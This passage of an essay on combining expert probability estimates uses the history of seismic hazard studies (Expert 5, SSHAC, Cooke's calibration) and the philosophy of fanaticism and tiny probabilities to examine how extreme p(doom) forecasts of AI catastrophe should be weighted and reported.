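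The department dropped Expert 5 from an early draft of its guidelines but restored the expert in the draft of March 1992, arguing that the resulting "conservative bias" would keep engineering assessments stable until a better study arrived in about two years. If an assessment called for major upgrades to an existing building, engineers were also to repeat it without Expert 5.

Reviewers from Oak Ridge, another Department of Energy site, objected that including Expert 5 raised the shaking that engineers had to plan for by about 25–40%. In comments printed by the department, they pointed out that engineers tend to add a little caution at every step of an evaluation, which can double or triple the final demands. For example, adding 30% at each of four steps multiplies the result by 2.9. They recommended choosing inputs without a deliberate bias and then testing how much the conclusion depends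 on them.

In another set of comments printed by the department, a reviewer asked how anyone would determine that an estimate was doubtful and whether there could be quantitative criteria. The reviewer added that the guidelines would be open to challenge if the method could be changed whenever it required expensive upgrades.

The final version left Expert 5 out. The Department of Energy told its sites to read the level of shaking at a chosen yearly probability from each study's median curve, take the geometric mean of the two levels, and multiply it by 1.65 or 1.80 to allow for uncertainty. For example, if the two levels were 0.10 g and 0.16 g, their geometric mean would be 0.126 g, and multiplying by 1.65 would give 0.21 g. The department removed the disputed model from the central estimate but kept an explicit margin for disagreement. It also doubted the low estimates, because one reviewer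 had found that some of EPRI's teams might have underestimated how often earthquakes occur.

Livermore had meanwhile gone back to its experts. In a draft study for Savannah River, the mean hazard at about 0.20 g fell to roughly an eighth of its earlier value, according to the Department of Energy. Expert 5 had revised the disputed model, but the department judged that this made little difference at Savannah River, a deep-soil site. Experts had also expressed uncertainty inconsistently. In early tests, narrowing the uncertainty about ground motion cut the mean hazard by about 30–50%. Some of the earthquake specialists also appeared to have made their ranges too wide.

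The second round of questioning eventually covered every plant in the original study. *Revised Livermore Seismic Hazard Estimates for 69 Nuclear Power Plant Sites* (Sobel, 1993) gave new figures after Livermore questioned both its earthquake and its ground-motion experts again. The final version followed in April 1994, and the NRC planned to use its estimates in future decisions.

This history supports dropping Expert 5's original model, since earthquake recordings contradicted it and the expert later changed it. It gives less support to dropping estimates just because they are extreme. Removing Expert 5 would not have fixed the other experts' problems with uncertainty, which Livermore found by questioning everyone again.

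### One in five or one in a hundred

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then sponsored a joint review by the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC), which published its recommendations in 1997. Outliers were a main reason for its new procedure. The committee warned that, with equal weights, one indefensibly high estimate can swamp all the others and produce an answer that even the estimate's author doesn't consider representative of the field.

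SSHAC defined an outlier expert as one whose interpretation is far from the rest of the panel's and who can't support it with data or reasoning that the other members and the person running the study find solid. By this definition, an engineer who has photographed a crack in the dam is not an outlier, however unusual their estimate.

The committee's example was an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of the highest possible intensity would occur throughout a large region of the United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives that opinion a fifth of the total weight. The organisers had chosen the expert as carefully as the other four, so reducing the expert's weight afterwards would seem to replace the panel's scientific judgement with their own.

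SSHAC's solution was to treat the panel as a sample of a wider community. The person running the study asks the panel, including the outlier, how many other specialists would agree with the outlier's view. If even the outlier accepts that only one seismologist in a hundred would, the view gets a weight of 1/100 instead of the 1/5 it would get as one of five panelists' views. *Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998) compares this to stratified sampling, in which a pollster who has interviewed too many people from a small group reduces the weight of their answers to match the group's share of the population.

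Suppose four panel members give estimates that average 3% and the fifth says 95%. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is 21.4%. If the fifth estimate gets 1/100 of the total weight, the mean is 3.9%. The panel can make this change without declaring the fifth member wrong, because the dispute is now about how common the opinion is.

The committee also tried to prevent such disputes. It asked each expert to evaluate all the credible models and left advocacy of a single model to invited speakers. Experts first gave their own estimates, then estimated what the whole field would conclude if everyone had the same information. This let an expert say without embarrassment that their estimate was lower than most colleagues' would be.

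SSHAC recommended agreeing in advance on formal criteria for removing an expert from a panel. It quoted the criteria from a study at Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site in Nevada. The organisers could consider removing an expert who championed one theory to the exclusion of all others, ignored the data, repeatedly failed to do the work, or was hostile or disruptive. The criteria did not include giving an extreme number.

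SSHAC saw no reason to reduce an estimate's weight if doing so would barely change the answer. It noted that an unusually low estimate seldom has much effect on the mean hazard, so the person running the study needn't argue over it. This saves effort, but low outliers then get less scrutiny than high ones. An analyst who followed the same advice but combined p(doom)s with the geometric mean of odds would give low outliers the most scrutiny.

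The NRC reports that earthquake studies have consistently applied the committee's procedure since 1997. Budnitz and colleagues thought its principles would suit other subjects, including flood risk and climate change. Its long use shows that regulators find it practical, but not that a weight of 1/100 makes the estimate more accurate.

### Counting opinions and testing them

Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, classify SSHAC's 1/100 rule as a census, a survey of how opinion is distributed across a field. A census gives an expert more weight for agreeing with others, whether or not the others are good experts. Cooke and Goossens prefer "rational consensus", in which the parties commit, before seeing the result, to a method that tests the experts against facts.

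The tests use seed questions, which come from the experts' own field and have answers that the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The expert should see a 5% chance that the true value is below the low value, a 45% chance that it is between the low and middle values, a 45% chance that it is between the middle and high values, and a 5% chance that it is above the high value. If the expert judges uncertainty well, about one of 20 true values should fall below the low value, nine in each of the two middle intervals, and one above the high value.

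An expert's calibration score is the probability that someone whose stated chances were accurate would do at least as badly by luck. The score is about 0.83 for an expert whose 20 true values split 1, 8, 9 and 2, but about 0.00014 for one whose values split 5, 5, 5 and 5, because half of them fell outside ranges that should have contained 90%. The method weights each expert by multiplying this score by a measure of how precise their answers are, and can give zero weight to anyone below a minimum calibration score. If these two experts were equally precise and both cleared the minimum, the first would get about 6,000 times the second's weight.

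Under this method, a lone dissenter with a good record can outweigh everyone else, which SSHAC's census doesn't allow. Cooke and Goossens had data from 45 panels, in which 521 experts made more than 67,000 judgements on subjects from volcanoes to food poisoning.

The method is hard to apply to p(doom), because seed questions help only if performance on them is relevant to the question that matters. The obvious candidates are short-term questions about AI, like those in the 2022 tournament, but nobody knows whether people who answer them well also estimate long-run risk better. Cooke and Goossens say that an analyst without suitable seed questions should pursue another goal, which may be the census they criticise. Their requirement that the parties choose the method before seeing the result still applies, since it doesn't depend on seed questions.

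The other fallback is political consensus, which gives equal weight to experts from different interested groups. If an analyst weighted the summit's median of 25%, the AI researchers' 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% equally, ignoring the differences in event and deadline, the arithmetic mean would be 10.1%. Equal weighting prevents the largest group from dominating the result simply because of its size, but the result then depends on who chooses the groups.

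Writing about climate change, Keith (1996) argues in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?* that analysts should usually keep widely divergent views separate rather than combine them. His reason is that the share of experts who hold a view is not the probability that the view is correct. If 99 of 100 seismologists had learned the same model from the same textbook, weighting views by headcount would give that model 99% of the weight even if nobody had tested it. The objection also applies to equal weights, because giving each expert on a panel of five a weight of one-fifth reflects only the size of the panel.

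SSHAC's defenders could reply that its aim was to represent the judgement of the informed scientific community as a whole. Budnitz and colleagues hold that public policy should do this, and a regulator who follows that judgement can defend a decision in court more easily than one who backs a lone expert. This aim is reasonable for a regulator, but the resulting figure is a summary of opinion. Anyone who uses it as the probability of an earthquake, or of a catastrophe, is assuming that a view is likely to be right in proportion to its popularity.

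Another option is to group experts by school of thought before combining their opinions. *Hierarchical Fusion of Expert Opinion in the TBM* (HaDuong, 2008) does this for 16 experts' opinions on how much the climate warms as carbon dioxide rises. Within a school, the method uses a rule that avoids counting shared evidence twice. Between schools, it assumes only that at least one is right, so a small school's view is still treated as possible however many experts belong to the others.

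For p(doom), an analyst could group people by the premise they disagree about and report a figure for each group. Suppose those who think AI systems can sustain their own improvement average 60%, and those who doubt it average 2%. Readers who accept the first figure if the premise is true and the second if it is false would get 7.8% if they give the premise a 10% chance, and 31% if they give it a 50% chance. The number of people in each group doesn't affect the result. However, the analyst would no longer supply the single answer that some officials will want.

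### Whose opinion counts as the community's

SSHAC could ask how many seismologists in a hundred would agree with an outlier because people broadly agree on who is a seismologist. For AI risk, people disagree about whether the relevant community is AI researchers, safety researchers, forecasters or some mixture, and that choice largely determines how much weight an extreme estimate gets.

At the 2026 summit, nine of the 59 attendees who shared their answers put the chance at 70% or more. If we treated the summit as the community, and all nine held roughly the pessimist's view, we would give the panel's 95% estimate a weight of about 15%. If we used superforecasters instead, the weight would probably be close to zero. The table shows how the panel's arithmetic mean changes with this weight when the remaining weight is split equally among the other nine estimates.

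| Weight of the 95% estimate | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% |
| 1% | 5.9% |
| 10% | 14.0% |
| 15% | 18.5% |

Each extra percentage point of weight adds about 0.9 points to the mean. The choice of community therefore matters much more than the choice between dropping and capping, which give means of 5.6% and 6.5%. An analyst who reports a weight of 1/100 without saying which community it refers to has left out the most important step.

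Asking the panel what the wider field thinks is also less reliable here. The tournament's most worried participants overestimated how worried the others were, so their answers would probably give their own view too much weight. Surveys are a better source, if the analyst accounts for who responded.

SSHAC's second condition is more of a problem because it makes the other panel members judge whether the outlier's reasoning is sound, which is what most of the dispute over AI is about. A panel of sceptics could declare any high estimate unsupported, and a panel drawn from the summit could do the same to Thorstad's estimate. A fairer version would require the majority to identify a specific error that people on both sides would recognise, such as giving two contradictory answers or multiplying the probabilities of several steps as if the steps were independent.

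The earthquake experts also had a kind of evidence that forecasters of p(doom) lack. Saguenay provided recordings to compare with Expert 5's model, and the highest hazard curve looked absurd against the historical record. No smaller catastrophe can test a forecast of extinction so directly. An analyst who drops an estimate of AI risk is therefore less likely than the Department of Energy was to learn whether the decision was right. That is a reason to prefer treatments that are easy to reverse. A reader can undo a down-weighting with one line of arithmetic if the report includes the original number.

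Much of the committee's procedure also applies here. An organiser can agree on grounds for removal in advance, base them on conduct and errors instead of distance from the other estimates, and let the dissenter reply before anyone changes a weight. If the reply reveals a mistake, the corrected number replaces the old one. An estimate with a clear error that its author can't or won't correct should be dropped, even if it lies in the middle of the panel's estimates. Capping suits an anonymous extreme answer given without reasons, because its direction may be informative even if the exact figure isn't. A reasoned estimate with no identified error should stay in the range, though it may deserve less than equal weight in the average if the panel has too many people like its author.

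### How the choice goes wrong

An analyst who sees the results before choosing a treatment can usually find one that gives a welcome answer. For the panel of ten, the five treatments and two averages in the first table give ten results, from 0.85% to 14.0%, and there is a respectable argument for each. Even an honest analyst who expects a low figure will find 14.0% suspicious and look for an outlier, but will see no reason to check 0.85%.

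The March 1992 earthquake draft had a version of this fault, since engineers were to recalculate without Expert 5 only if the first result called for major upgrades. If a site failed with the expert included and then passed without, its managers would have a strong reason to prefer the second result, while a site that passed the first time would never be retested.

Adjusting only the highest or only the lowest estimates is a related mistake. In the first table, reducing the weight of the 95% estimate alone halves the geometric mean of odds, from 1.7% to 0.85%, while reducing the weights of both ends raises it to 2.3%. A rule with cutoffs at both ends can also be one-sided. In the tournament, excluding anyone above 90% or below 1% would remove more than half of the superforecasters for answering too low, since their median was 0.38%, and almost nobody for answering too high. Dropping a fixed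 share of answers from each end avoids this, although it can still remove informed people from one side and careless ones from the other.

A two-sided rule can still favour one side if the analyst allows exceptions. The March 1992 draft kept Expert 5 partly because too much caution seemed safer than too little. The same argument tempts anyone who works on catastrophic risks. It is better to report the probability without a safety margin and let decision-makers add one openly, as the Department of Energy finally did with its multipliers. Otherwise, a cautious forecaster, a cautious analyst and a cautious official may each add a margin without knowing about the others' margins.

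Trimming can accumulate in the same way. Suppose one analyst drops the highest and lowest of the ten estimates, and a second analyst, given only the remaining eight, does the same. Each has applied a moderate rule, but together they have removed four of the ten estimates and shrunk the range from 0.0001–95% to 0.5–10%. A reader of the second analysis would not learn that anyone had said 95%.

Leaving out the untrimmed figures does more damage than choosing a poor treatment. Samotsvety disclosed the untrimmed result of its London forecast, so readers could judge the decision to trim. If it had published only the trimmed figure, they couldn't have known how much the result depended on two forecasters.

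### What a report should show

A report that combines estimates of p(doom) should first quote the question exactly as people saw it, including the event, the deadline and any conditions, and say how many people the organisers asked and how many answered. It should then list every estimate or, if there are too many, at least the highest, the lowest and the quartiles. It should also say how many estimates were exactly zero and give any number the analyst substituted for them.

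The report should next give the treatment and the date the analyst chose it. If the analyst chose it after seeing the answers, the report should disclose that and give the result for each reasonable alternative. For every estimate given less weight because of an error, readers should be able to find the error, the author's reply and the result with the estimate restored to its original weight. When a weight depends on how common an opinion is, the report should name the community and the source of the figure, such as a survey.

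SSHAC asked each expert to document both their own position and their view of the field's position. Anonymous surveys can't collect that much detail, but they can ask for a sentence or two of reasons and publish the reasons given for extreme answers. Cooke and Goossens want experts' names and assessments open to review. But where a frank answer may harm someone's career, requiring names could push people toward moderate numbers, so publishing reasons without names seems the better compromise.

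For the invented panel, the main results fit in a short paragraph:

> Ten people estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. Their answers ranged from 0.0001% to 95%, with a median of 4%. The arithmetic mean was 14.0%, and the geometric mean of odds was 1.7%. Before collecting the answers, we decided to also report both averages without the highest and lowest estimates. Those averages were 5.6% and 2.4%, respectively. We found no error in either extreme estimate, and the appendix includes the reasons given for each.

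Readers who distrust the 95% estimate can use the trimmed figures, and those who are convinced by the reasons given for it can see how much it would move the average. Neither could do so if the paragraph gave only "5.6%, after removing outliers".

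## Judging whether a kept estimate takes over the decision

Whether an extreme estimate kept in a report determines what a government does depends on how the government turns the estimates into a choice.

The usual method is to choose the act with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. This requires a single probability of catastrophe, so the government has to average the estimates first. Someone with a tenth of the weight can contribute at most ten percentage points to that average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the claim that this kind of theory describes all rational preferences. A government that won't settle on one probability needs another rule, and some alternatives give one person much more influence.

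### The worst-case rule

Under the worst-case rule, the government picks the act f with the highest value of

min E_P[u(f)], over every prior P in the set C

where E_P[u(f)] is the act's expected utility if P is right.

An example with two urns shows why someone would choose this way. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A ticket pays $100 if the ball drawn is the chosen colour. Many people prefer to draw from the known urn whichever colour they bet on. No single probability explains this, because red and black can't both have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn. But someone whose priors for red run from 40% to 60% has a worst-case expected payoff of $40 on either colour, compared with $50 from the known urn.

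In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that people whose preferences satisfy a short list of conditions choose as if they were following this rule. The most characteristic condition is uncertainty aversion, which means that if you are indifferent between two acts, you never rank a random mixture of them below either one. In the unknown urn, tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on gives you a 50% chance of winning whatever the mix of colours, so a cautious person may well prefer the coin toss to either bet. Because the theorem derives the set of priors from a person's choices, it gives a government no guidance on whose estimates of p(doom) to include.

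Suppose a policy costs 5% of the future's value and cuts the risk of existential catastrophe by a tenth, so that a 20% risk becomes 18%. Let a future without a catastrophe be worth 1 and a catastrophe 0, and suppose we pay the 0.05 whether or not the catastrophe happens. If the risk without the policy is p, the expected values are

without the policy: 1 − p

with the policy: 1 − 0.9p − 0.05 = 0.95 − 0.9p

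Both fall as p rises, so the worst case is always the highest estimate in the set.

| Highest estimate in the set | Worst case with the policy | Worst case without it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.095 | 0.05 | Adopt |
| 20% | 0.77 | 0.80 | Reject |

The policy is worth its cost only if the risk is above 50%. Nine of the ten people in the invented panel put the risk at 20% or less, and both averages are far below 50%, so a government that used either average would reject the policy. Under the worst-case rule, the government would adopt it because of the one person who says 95%.

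Giving the dissenter's estimate less weight doesn't help, because the rule doesn't use weights. The dissenter only needs to be in the set to affect the choice. The person who says 0.0001% is also in the set but has no effect on the choice.

More generally, a government following this rule adopts a policy if the highest estimate, multiplied by the share of the risk the policy removes, exceeds the policy's cost as a share of the future's value. For a policy that cuts the risk by a tenth, the government would pay up to 2% of the future's value if the highest estimate is 20%, and up to 9.5% if it is 95%.

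A near-zero estimate can determine the decision if the government requires unanimity. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes choosing by the worst case from choosing an act only when its expected value is at least as high as the alternative's under every prior in the set. Suppose another policy gives up much less, 0.005% of the future's value, and also cuts the risk by a tenth. It is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.05%, as nine of the ten panel members believe. If the government changes policy only when every estimate favours doing so, the person who says 0.0001% can block it alone.

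### The case for fanaticism

A tiny probability can also dominate a decision when everyone agrees on it, if the stakes are high enough. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines fanaticism as the view that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V so large that an ε chance of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

Wilkinson gives the example of a donor choosing between two charities. The donor can spend $2,000 on malaria bednets, which would certainly save one life, or on research into computing with an exotic form of matter, which has a minuscule chance of eventually making infinitely many blissful lives possible. If value adds up without limit across lives, expected value theory favours the research however small that chance is. The same reasoning applies to finite payoffs, since a chance ε of a payoff V has a higher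 expected value than a certain payoff v whenever V is larger than v ÷ ε.

Many people take this as a refutation of expected value theory. Wilkinson replies that denying fanaticism causes worse problems, even for people who never accepted that theory. One argument proceeds by small steps. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives a version in which a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives 100 years with 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the odds, so each looks worth making. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10^50,000 years but has less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and the person dies that night.

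Anyone who thinks the last ticket is worse than the first has two options. They can refuse one of the trades, however large the prize, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or they can deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Beckstead and Thomas call accepting every trade recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism.

Timidity has strange consequences. If refusing a trade makes sense because the value of happy lives has an upper limit, the value of helping people today depends on how close the universe already is to that limit. Beckstead and Thomas point out that greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of poor people could then have trivial value because things had gone well in remote galaxies long ago.

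Wilkinson also argues that a ranking of options shouldn't change when all the benefits are scaled up equally. Suppose someone holds that a one-in-a-billion chance of saving lives, however many, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain, but can be better than saving one. Multiplying the lives in the second comparison by 1,000 turns it into the first, yet the person's ranking changes. They could avoid this by holding that the long shot is never better than a certain benefit, however small. But then, somewhere between one in a billion and certainty, there must be two almost identical probabilities where even an astronomical benefit at the lower one is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

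Wilkinson's last argument involves the ancient Indus Valley, a civilisation about which historians know little. Suppose you care about the total value of everything that ever happens, and you are very unsure how good life was there. If your uncertainty has heavy enough tails, as in a wide Cauchy distribution, adding it to both options makes the long shot at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total, and more likely to reach some totals. Almost everyone accepts that this makes the long shot better. But if you reject fanaticism, you also know that you would no longer consider it better once archaeologists told you how good life in the Indus Valley had been, whatever they had found. Wilkinson considers this inconsistency more absurd than fanaticism.

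### The case for discounting tiny probabilities

Opponents of fanaticism start with cases in which accepting it means giving your money to a stranger. *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) describes one such case, Pascal's Mugging, which Bostrom developed from earlier informal discussions. A stranger promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion happy days in the Seventh Dimension in return for a small payment. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but unless your doubt grows as fast as the promise, they can raise the number of days until paying has the higher expected value.

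In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) concludes from such cases that we should treat very small probabilities as zero when we make decisions, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to a 1714 letter by the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli. In 1777, the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything less likely than one in 10,000.

Monton also argues that maximising expected value works well for someone who can repeat a gamble until the wins and losses average out, but that nobody lives long enough for this to happen with one-in-a-trillion bets. Wilkinson accepts that this has force when people are choosing for their own benefit, but replies that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many different people, and over enough of them even long shots will sometimes succeed. Kosonen points out that this reply doesn't cover every case. In an invented dialogue,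 Satan repeatedly offers humanity a gamble with an enormous expected value and almost no chance of success. Everyone who accepts it suffers, and the wins that would make up for the losses would almost certainly never come.

The simplest objection to fanaticism is that it is very hard to believe. Wilkinson answers that people's intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. This is a reason to distrust the intuition against fanaticism, but it doesn't show that fanaticism is correct.

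Fanaticism also has formal problems. In the St Petersburg game, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of value, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on without end. Every prize is finite, but the expected value is infinite. A player who maximises expected value would therefore trade any prize they had won for another turn, even though every prize they could win next is one they would also trade away. Beckstead and Thomas show that a similar gamble causes trouble for any reckless view, not just expected value theory. They also show that, on modest further assumptions, reckless people prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. A civilisation that thought this way might devote nearly all its resources to a search for infinite value that was almost certain to fail, instead of building a utopia.

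It is hard to state a rule for discounting small probabilities that avoids absurd results. *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting (2023)* points out that some lotteries contain only unlikely outcomes, none of which we should ignore. In a fair raffle with a million different prizes, each prize has a one-in-a-million chance, but a ticket still has value. Beckstead and Thomas add that whether we ignore an outcome can depend on how finely we describe it. A person may have a 50% chance of living ten more happy years, but each exact way those years could go has almost no chance of happening.

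A more careful version ignores only the most extreme outcomes at each end, up to a fixed total probability. Pruss (2022) proposes a similar rule that applies capping to outcomes instead of people, so that extreme values count only as much as a cut-off value. This approach solves the raffle problem, but any sharp threshold still produces odd results nearby. Under the version that Beckstead and Thomas examine, creating 10^80 good lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one good life with a probability just above it.

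Other philosophers are still looking for a workable middle position. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues for a decision theory under which we don't pursue tiny probabilities of enormous value. *Expected Value Fanaticism* lists knowledge-based discounting, or ignoring possibilities we know won't happen, as a possible response. Applying this discounting to AI risk would bring back the original dispute, because sceptics and pessimists disagree about what anyone knows.

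Each side seems to argue better against the other position than for its own. A government can't wait for philosophers to settle the dispute, but it may not have to, because the answer matters only when the probability is tiny.

### Ignoring a probability and ignoring a person

Dropping the 95% estimate on the grounds that we can't let every remote possibility run our lives confuses a small weight with a small probability. If an analyst gives the estimate a weight of 1/100, it contributes 0.95%, or about one in 105, to the overall risk. People buy insurance and governments build flood defences against less likely dangers without being considered fanatical. Buffon's threshold for ignoring a risk is about 95 times lower than this contribution.

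At a weight of one in a billion, the estimate would contribute about one in a billion to the overall probability of catastrophe, and acting on that alone would require something like fanaticism. But such a weight is very hard to justify, because the analyst would have to be as sure that the dissenter is wrong as that a particular ticket will lose a billion-ticket lottery.

An analyst who discounts tiny probabilities should combine the estimates before checking whether the total is below the threshold. Suppose 10,000 people, each with a weight of one in 10,000, all put the risk at 50%. Each contributes one in 20,000, which Buffon would have ignored. An analyst who checked the contributions one at a time would discard them all and arrive at zero, although everyone agreed on 50%. The same problem arises with finely described outcomes.

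A threshold can also be applied to the wrong probability. A donor may accept an estimate that the risk of catastrophe is 5% but see only a one-in-10-billion chance that their own gift will prevent it. Ten million such gifts would together cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, yet donors who each applied the threshold to their own gift would ignore it. Kosonen's thesis discusses such conflicts between what each person should do and what the group should do. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing a seat belt is not fanatical, although the chance that it matters is tiny, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for one-in-a-million odds. Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, and doing so habitually reduces a much larger lifetime risk. For a government, the relevant probability is usually the chance that the whole programme will prevent a catastrophe.

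### Near-zero estimates and enormous stakes

If someone ignores probabilities below a threshold, how they treat the lowest estimates can decide whether a risk counts at all. Suppose four people put the risk at 0.1% and a fifth puts it at one in a trillion. The geometric mean of odds is about one in 63,000, which is below Buffon's threshold, so the government ignores the danger. Without the fifth estimate, the result is one in 1,000, and the government takes the danger seriously. The arithmetic mean would be above the threshold either way, at 0.08% with the fifth estimate and 0.1% without it. Samotsvety's trimmed and untrimmed results for London would also fall on opposite sides of a threshold of one in 100,000.

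For someone who doesn't discount, even Thorstad's estimate of one in five million may not be low enough to justify doing nothing. Bostrom has suggested that humanity could thrive on Earth for another billion years, which might mean 10^16 future lives. At Thorstad's probability, cutting the risk by a tenth would then save

1/10 × 1/5,000,000 × 10^16 = 200 million

lives in expectation. A programme that cost as much as saving a million people today would be a bargain. A sceptic who wants to resist this conclusion has to add something to the low estimate, such as a threshold, an upper limit on the value of the future, or a reason to doubt that the programme would work.

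The last of these is stronger than it may look. The programme lowers the risk by only one in 50 million. If it also had a one-in-10-million chance of causing an existential catastrophe in some other way, for example by delaying a technology that would have prevented one, it would do more harm than good. Nobody can estimate side effects that small. Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar problem with infinite payoffs, where it often seems impossible to tell how our actions change the probability of getting one.

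Enormous stakes also don't affect the decision when the loss from a policy grows in proportion to them. The policy in the earlier example loses 5% of the future's value. If the future is a trillion times more valuable, the loss is a trillion times larger, and the policy is still worth adopting only if the risk is above 50%. Arguments from astronomical stakes are therefore strong when a policy costs a fixed sum of money today, but not when it causes a permanent loss, such as giving up a technology that would have improved every later century.

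In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen (2023) examines whether discounting tiny probabilities undermines longtermism, the view that what matters most about our acts is their effect on the far future. According to *summary tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, Kosonen argues that it doesn't. Most of the medians collected so far are too high for a discounter to dismiss the risk itself. Even the superforecasters' 0.38% is 38 times Buffon's threshold.

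### Should one voice be able to decide?

Those who would keep every estimate can argue that excluding the dissenter's has the same effect as being certain that the dissenter is wrong, and that nobody in this debate has evidence strong enough to justify certainty. Exclusion can also change what a government does. Suppose a policy sacrifices 0.55% of the future's value and cuts the risk by a tenth. It is worthwhile if the risk is above 5.5%. With the 95% estimate excluded, the panel's arithmetic mean is 5.0%, and the government rejects the policy. With a weight of only 1/100 on that estimate, the mean is 5.9%, and the government adopts it. If the dissenter has noticed a real danger that the others missed, exclusion discards the panel's most important evidence.

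Those who would exclude extreme estimates can answer that a rule that lets an estimate determine the decision just by being included rewards confidence instead of evidence. Suppose a panel member believes the risk is 20% but wants the government to adopt the policy that costs 5%. Under the worst-case rule, they can get that policy adopted by reporting 60%. If the government instead averaged ten equally weighted estimates, the same exaggeration would raise the result by only four percentage points.

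Under this rule, the dissenter can be imaginary. If the set includes every estimate that anyone might conceivably give, its upper end is always 100%, and the government will sacrifice up to 10% of the future's value for any policy that cuts the risk by a tenth, whatever the evidence about AI. Someone can then control the decision by inventing a probability, much as the stranger in Pascal's Mugging does by inventing a payoff, except that the government doesn't need to believe them even slightly.

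Defenders of inclusion can reply that an estimate should be kept only if there are reasons for it, and an invented estimate has none. Requiring an argument that survives the checks for error would exclude fraudulent and careless estimates, but one honest, careful person who says 60% would still overrule any number of honest, careful people who say 5%. The fault seems to lie more in using a rule that ignores how credible each estimate is than in keeping the dissenter.

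Weights solve this for estimates of probability, because no probability exceeds 100%. They don't solve it for estimates of what is at stake. If nine people say that the future holds 10^10 lives and a tenth says 10^30, giving the tenth a weight of 1/100 still produces an average of 10^28. Beckstead and Thomas prove a similar result about moral theories. Suppose someone is unsure which theory of value is right, handles that uncertainty by maximising expected utility, and never goes against a preference that all the theories share. Their overall utility is then a weighted sum

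u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ

in which every theory they give any credence to has a positive weight α. If one of the theories is reckless, its utility has no upper limit, so the sum has none either, and the person must be reckless too. Beckstead and Thomas note that one could treat this as an objection to the method, and that some philosophers instead follow only the theory they find most probable. An analyst worried about one person taking over a decision should therefore check the estimates of the future's value as carefully as the estimates of p(doom).

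### Rules between the average and the worst case

Several rules allow for caution without relying on the worst case alone. One, named after the economist Leonid Hurwicz, takes a weighted average of each act's worst and best cases. With equal weights and the panel's full range of 0.0001% to 95%, the original policy scores

½ × 0.095 + ½ × 0.95 = 0.5225

while doing nothing scores ½ × 0.05 + ½ × 1 = 0.525, so the government narrowly rejects the policy. It would adopt the policy if the worst case had more than about 53% of the weight. Here the near-zero estimate finally has some influence, because it supplies the best case. But the eight people in the middle have none. If the worst case has 60% of the weight, a highest estimate of 84% leads to adoption and one of 83% to rejection, whatever those eight people think.

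The philosopher Brian Hill proposes using a wider set of priors as the stakes rise, on the principle that important decisions should rest only on beliefs held with great confidence. For the panel, a government might use 1–10% for routine spending, 0.1–20% for major programmes and the full range for the gravest decisions. Under the worst-case rule, the government would reject the policy if it were classed as a major programme but adopt it if it were classed as one of the gravest decisions.

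This gives a reason to treat the same dissenter differently in different decisions. But whether to give up 5% of the future's value is surely among the gravest decisions, so the 95% estimate would still determine the outcome. Measuring the stakes by the size of the policy also has an awkward result. Suppose the government could adopt a thousandth of the policy, giving up a thousandth as much value for a thousandth of the effect. It would treat this as a smaller matter, use the narrower set and reject it, even though it would adopt the whole policy.

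The smooth ambiguity model, developed by the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, brings the weights back. It scores an act as

w₁φ(V₁) + w₂φ(V₂) + … + wₙφ(Vₙ)

where Vᵢ is the act's expected value if person i's estimate is right, wᵢ is that person's weight, and φ is a curve that gets flatter as V rises. The flattening means that an improvement counts for more where the prospects are bad. If φ is a straight line, the rule is the same as using the arithmetic mean, and the more sharply the curve bends, the closer the rule comes to the worst case.

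The table shows how much weight the 95% estimate would need for the government to adopt the policy, if the other nine panel members split the remaining weight equally.

| Rule | Weight at which the policy becomes worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 50% |
| Smooth model with φ(V) = log V | 7% |
| Smooth model with φ(V) = −1/V | 0.5% |
| Worst-case rule | Any, as long as the estimate is in the set |

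With the logarithmic curve, the policy passes if the dissenter gets an equal weight of 1/10 but fails if the weight is 1/100. With the more cautious curve, it passes at both weights. The lowest estimate has almost no effect under either curve, and replacing it with zero would not change the figures in the table.

The smooth model can still go wrong when an estimate is close to certainty. If the dissenter said 99.99% instead of 95%, the weight needed under the logarithmic curve would fall from 7% to 0.8%. If they said exactly 100%, doing nothing would have an expected value of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, and the government would have to adopt the policy however little weight it gave the dissenter. An analyst using this curve should ask for any estimate of 100% to be corrected, just as they would for an estimate of zero under the geometric mean of odds.

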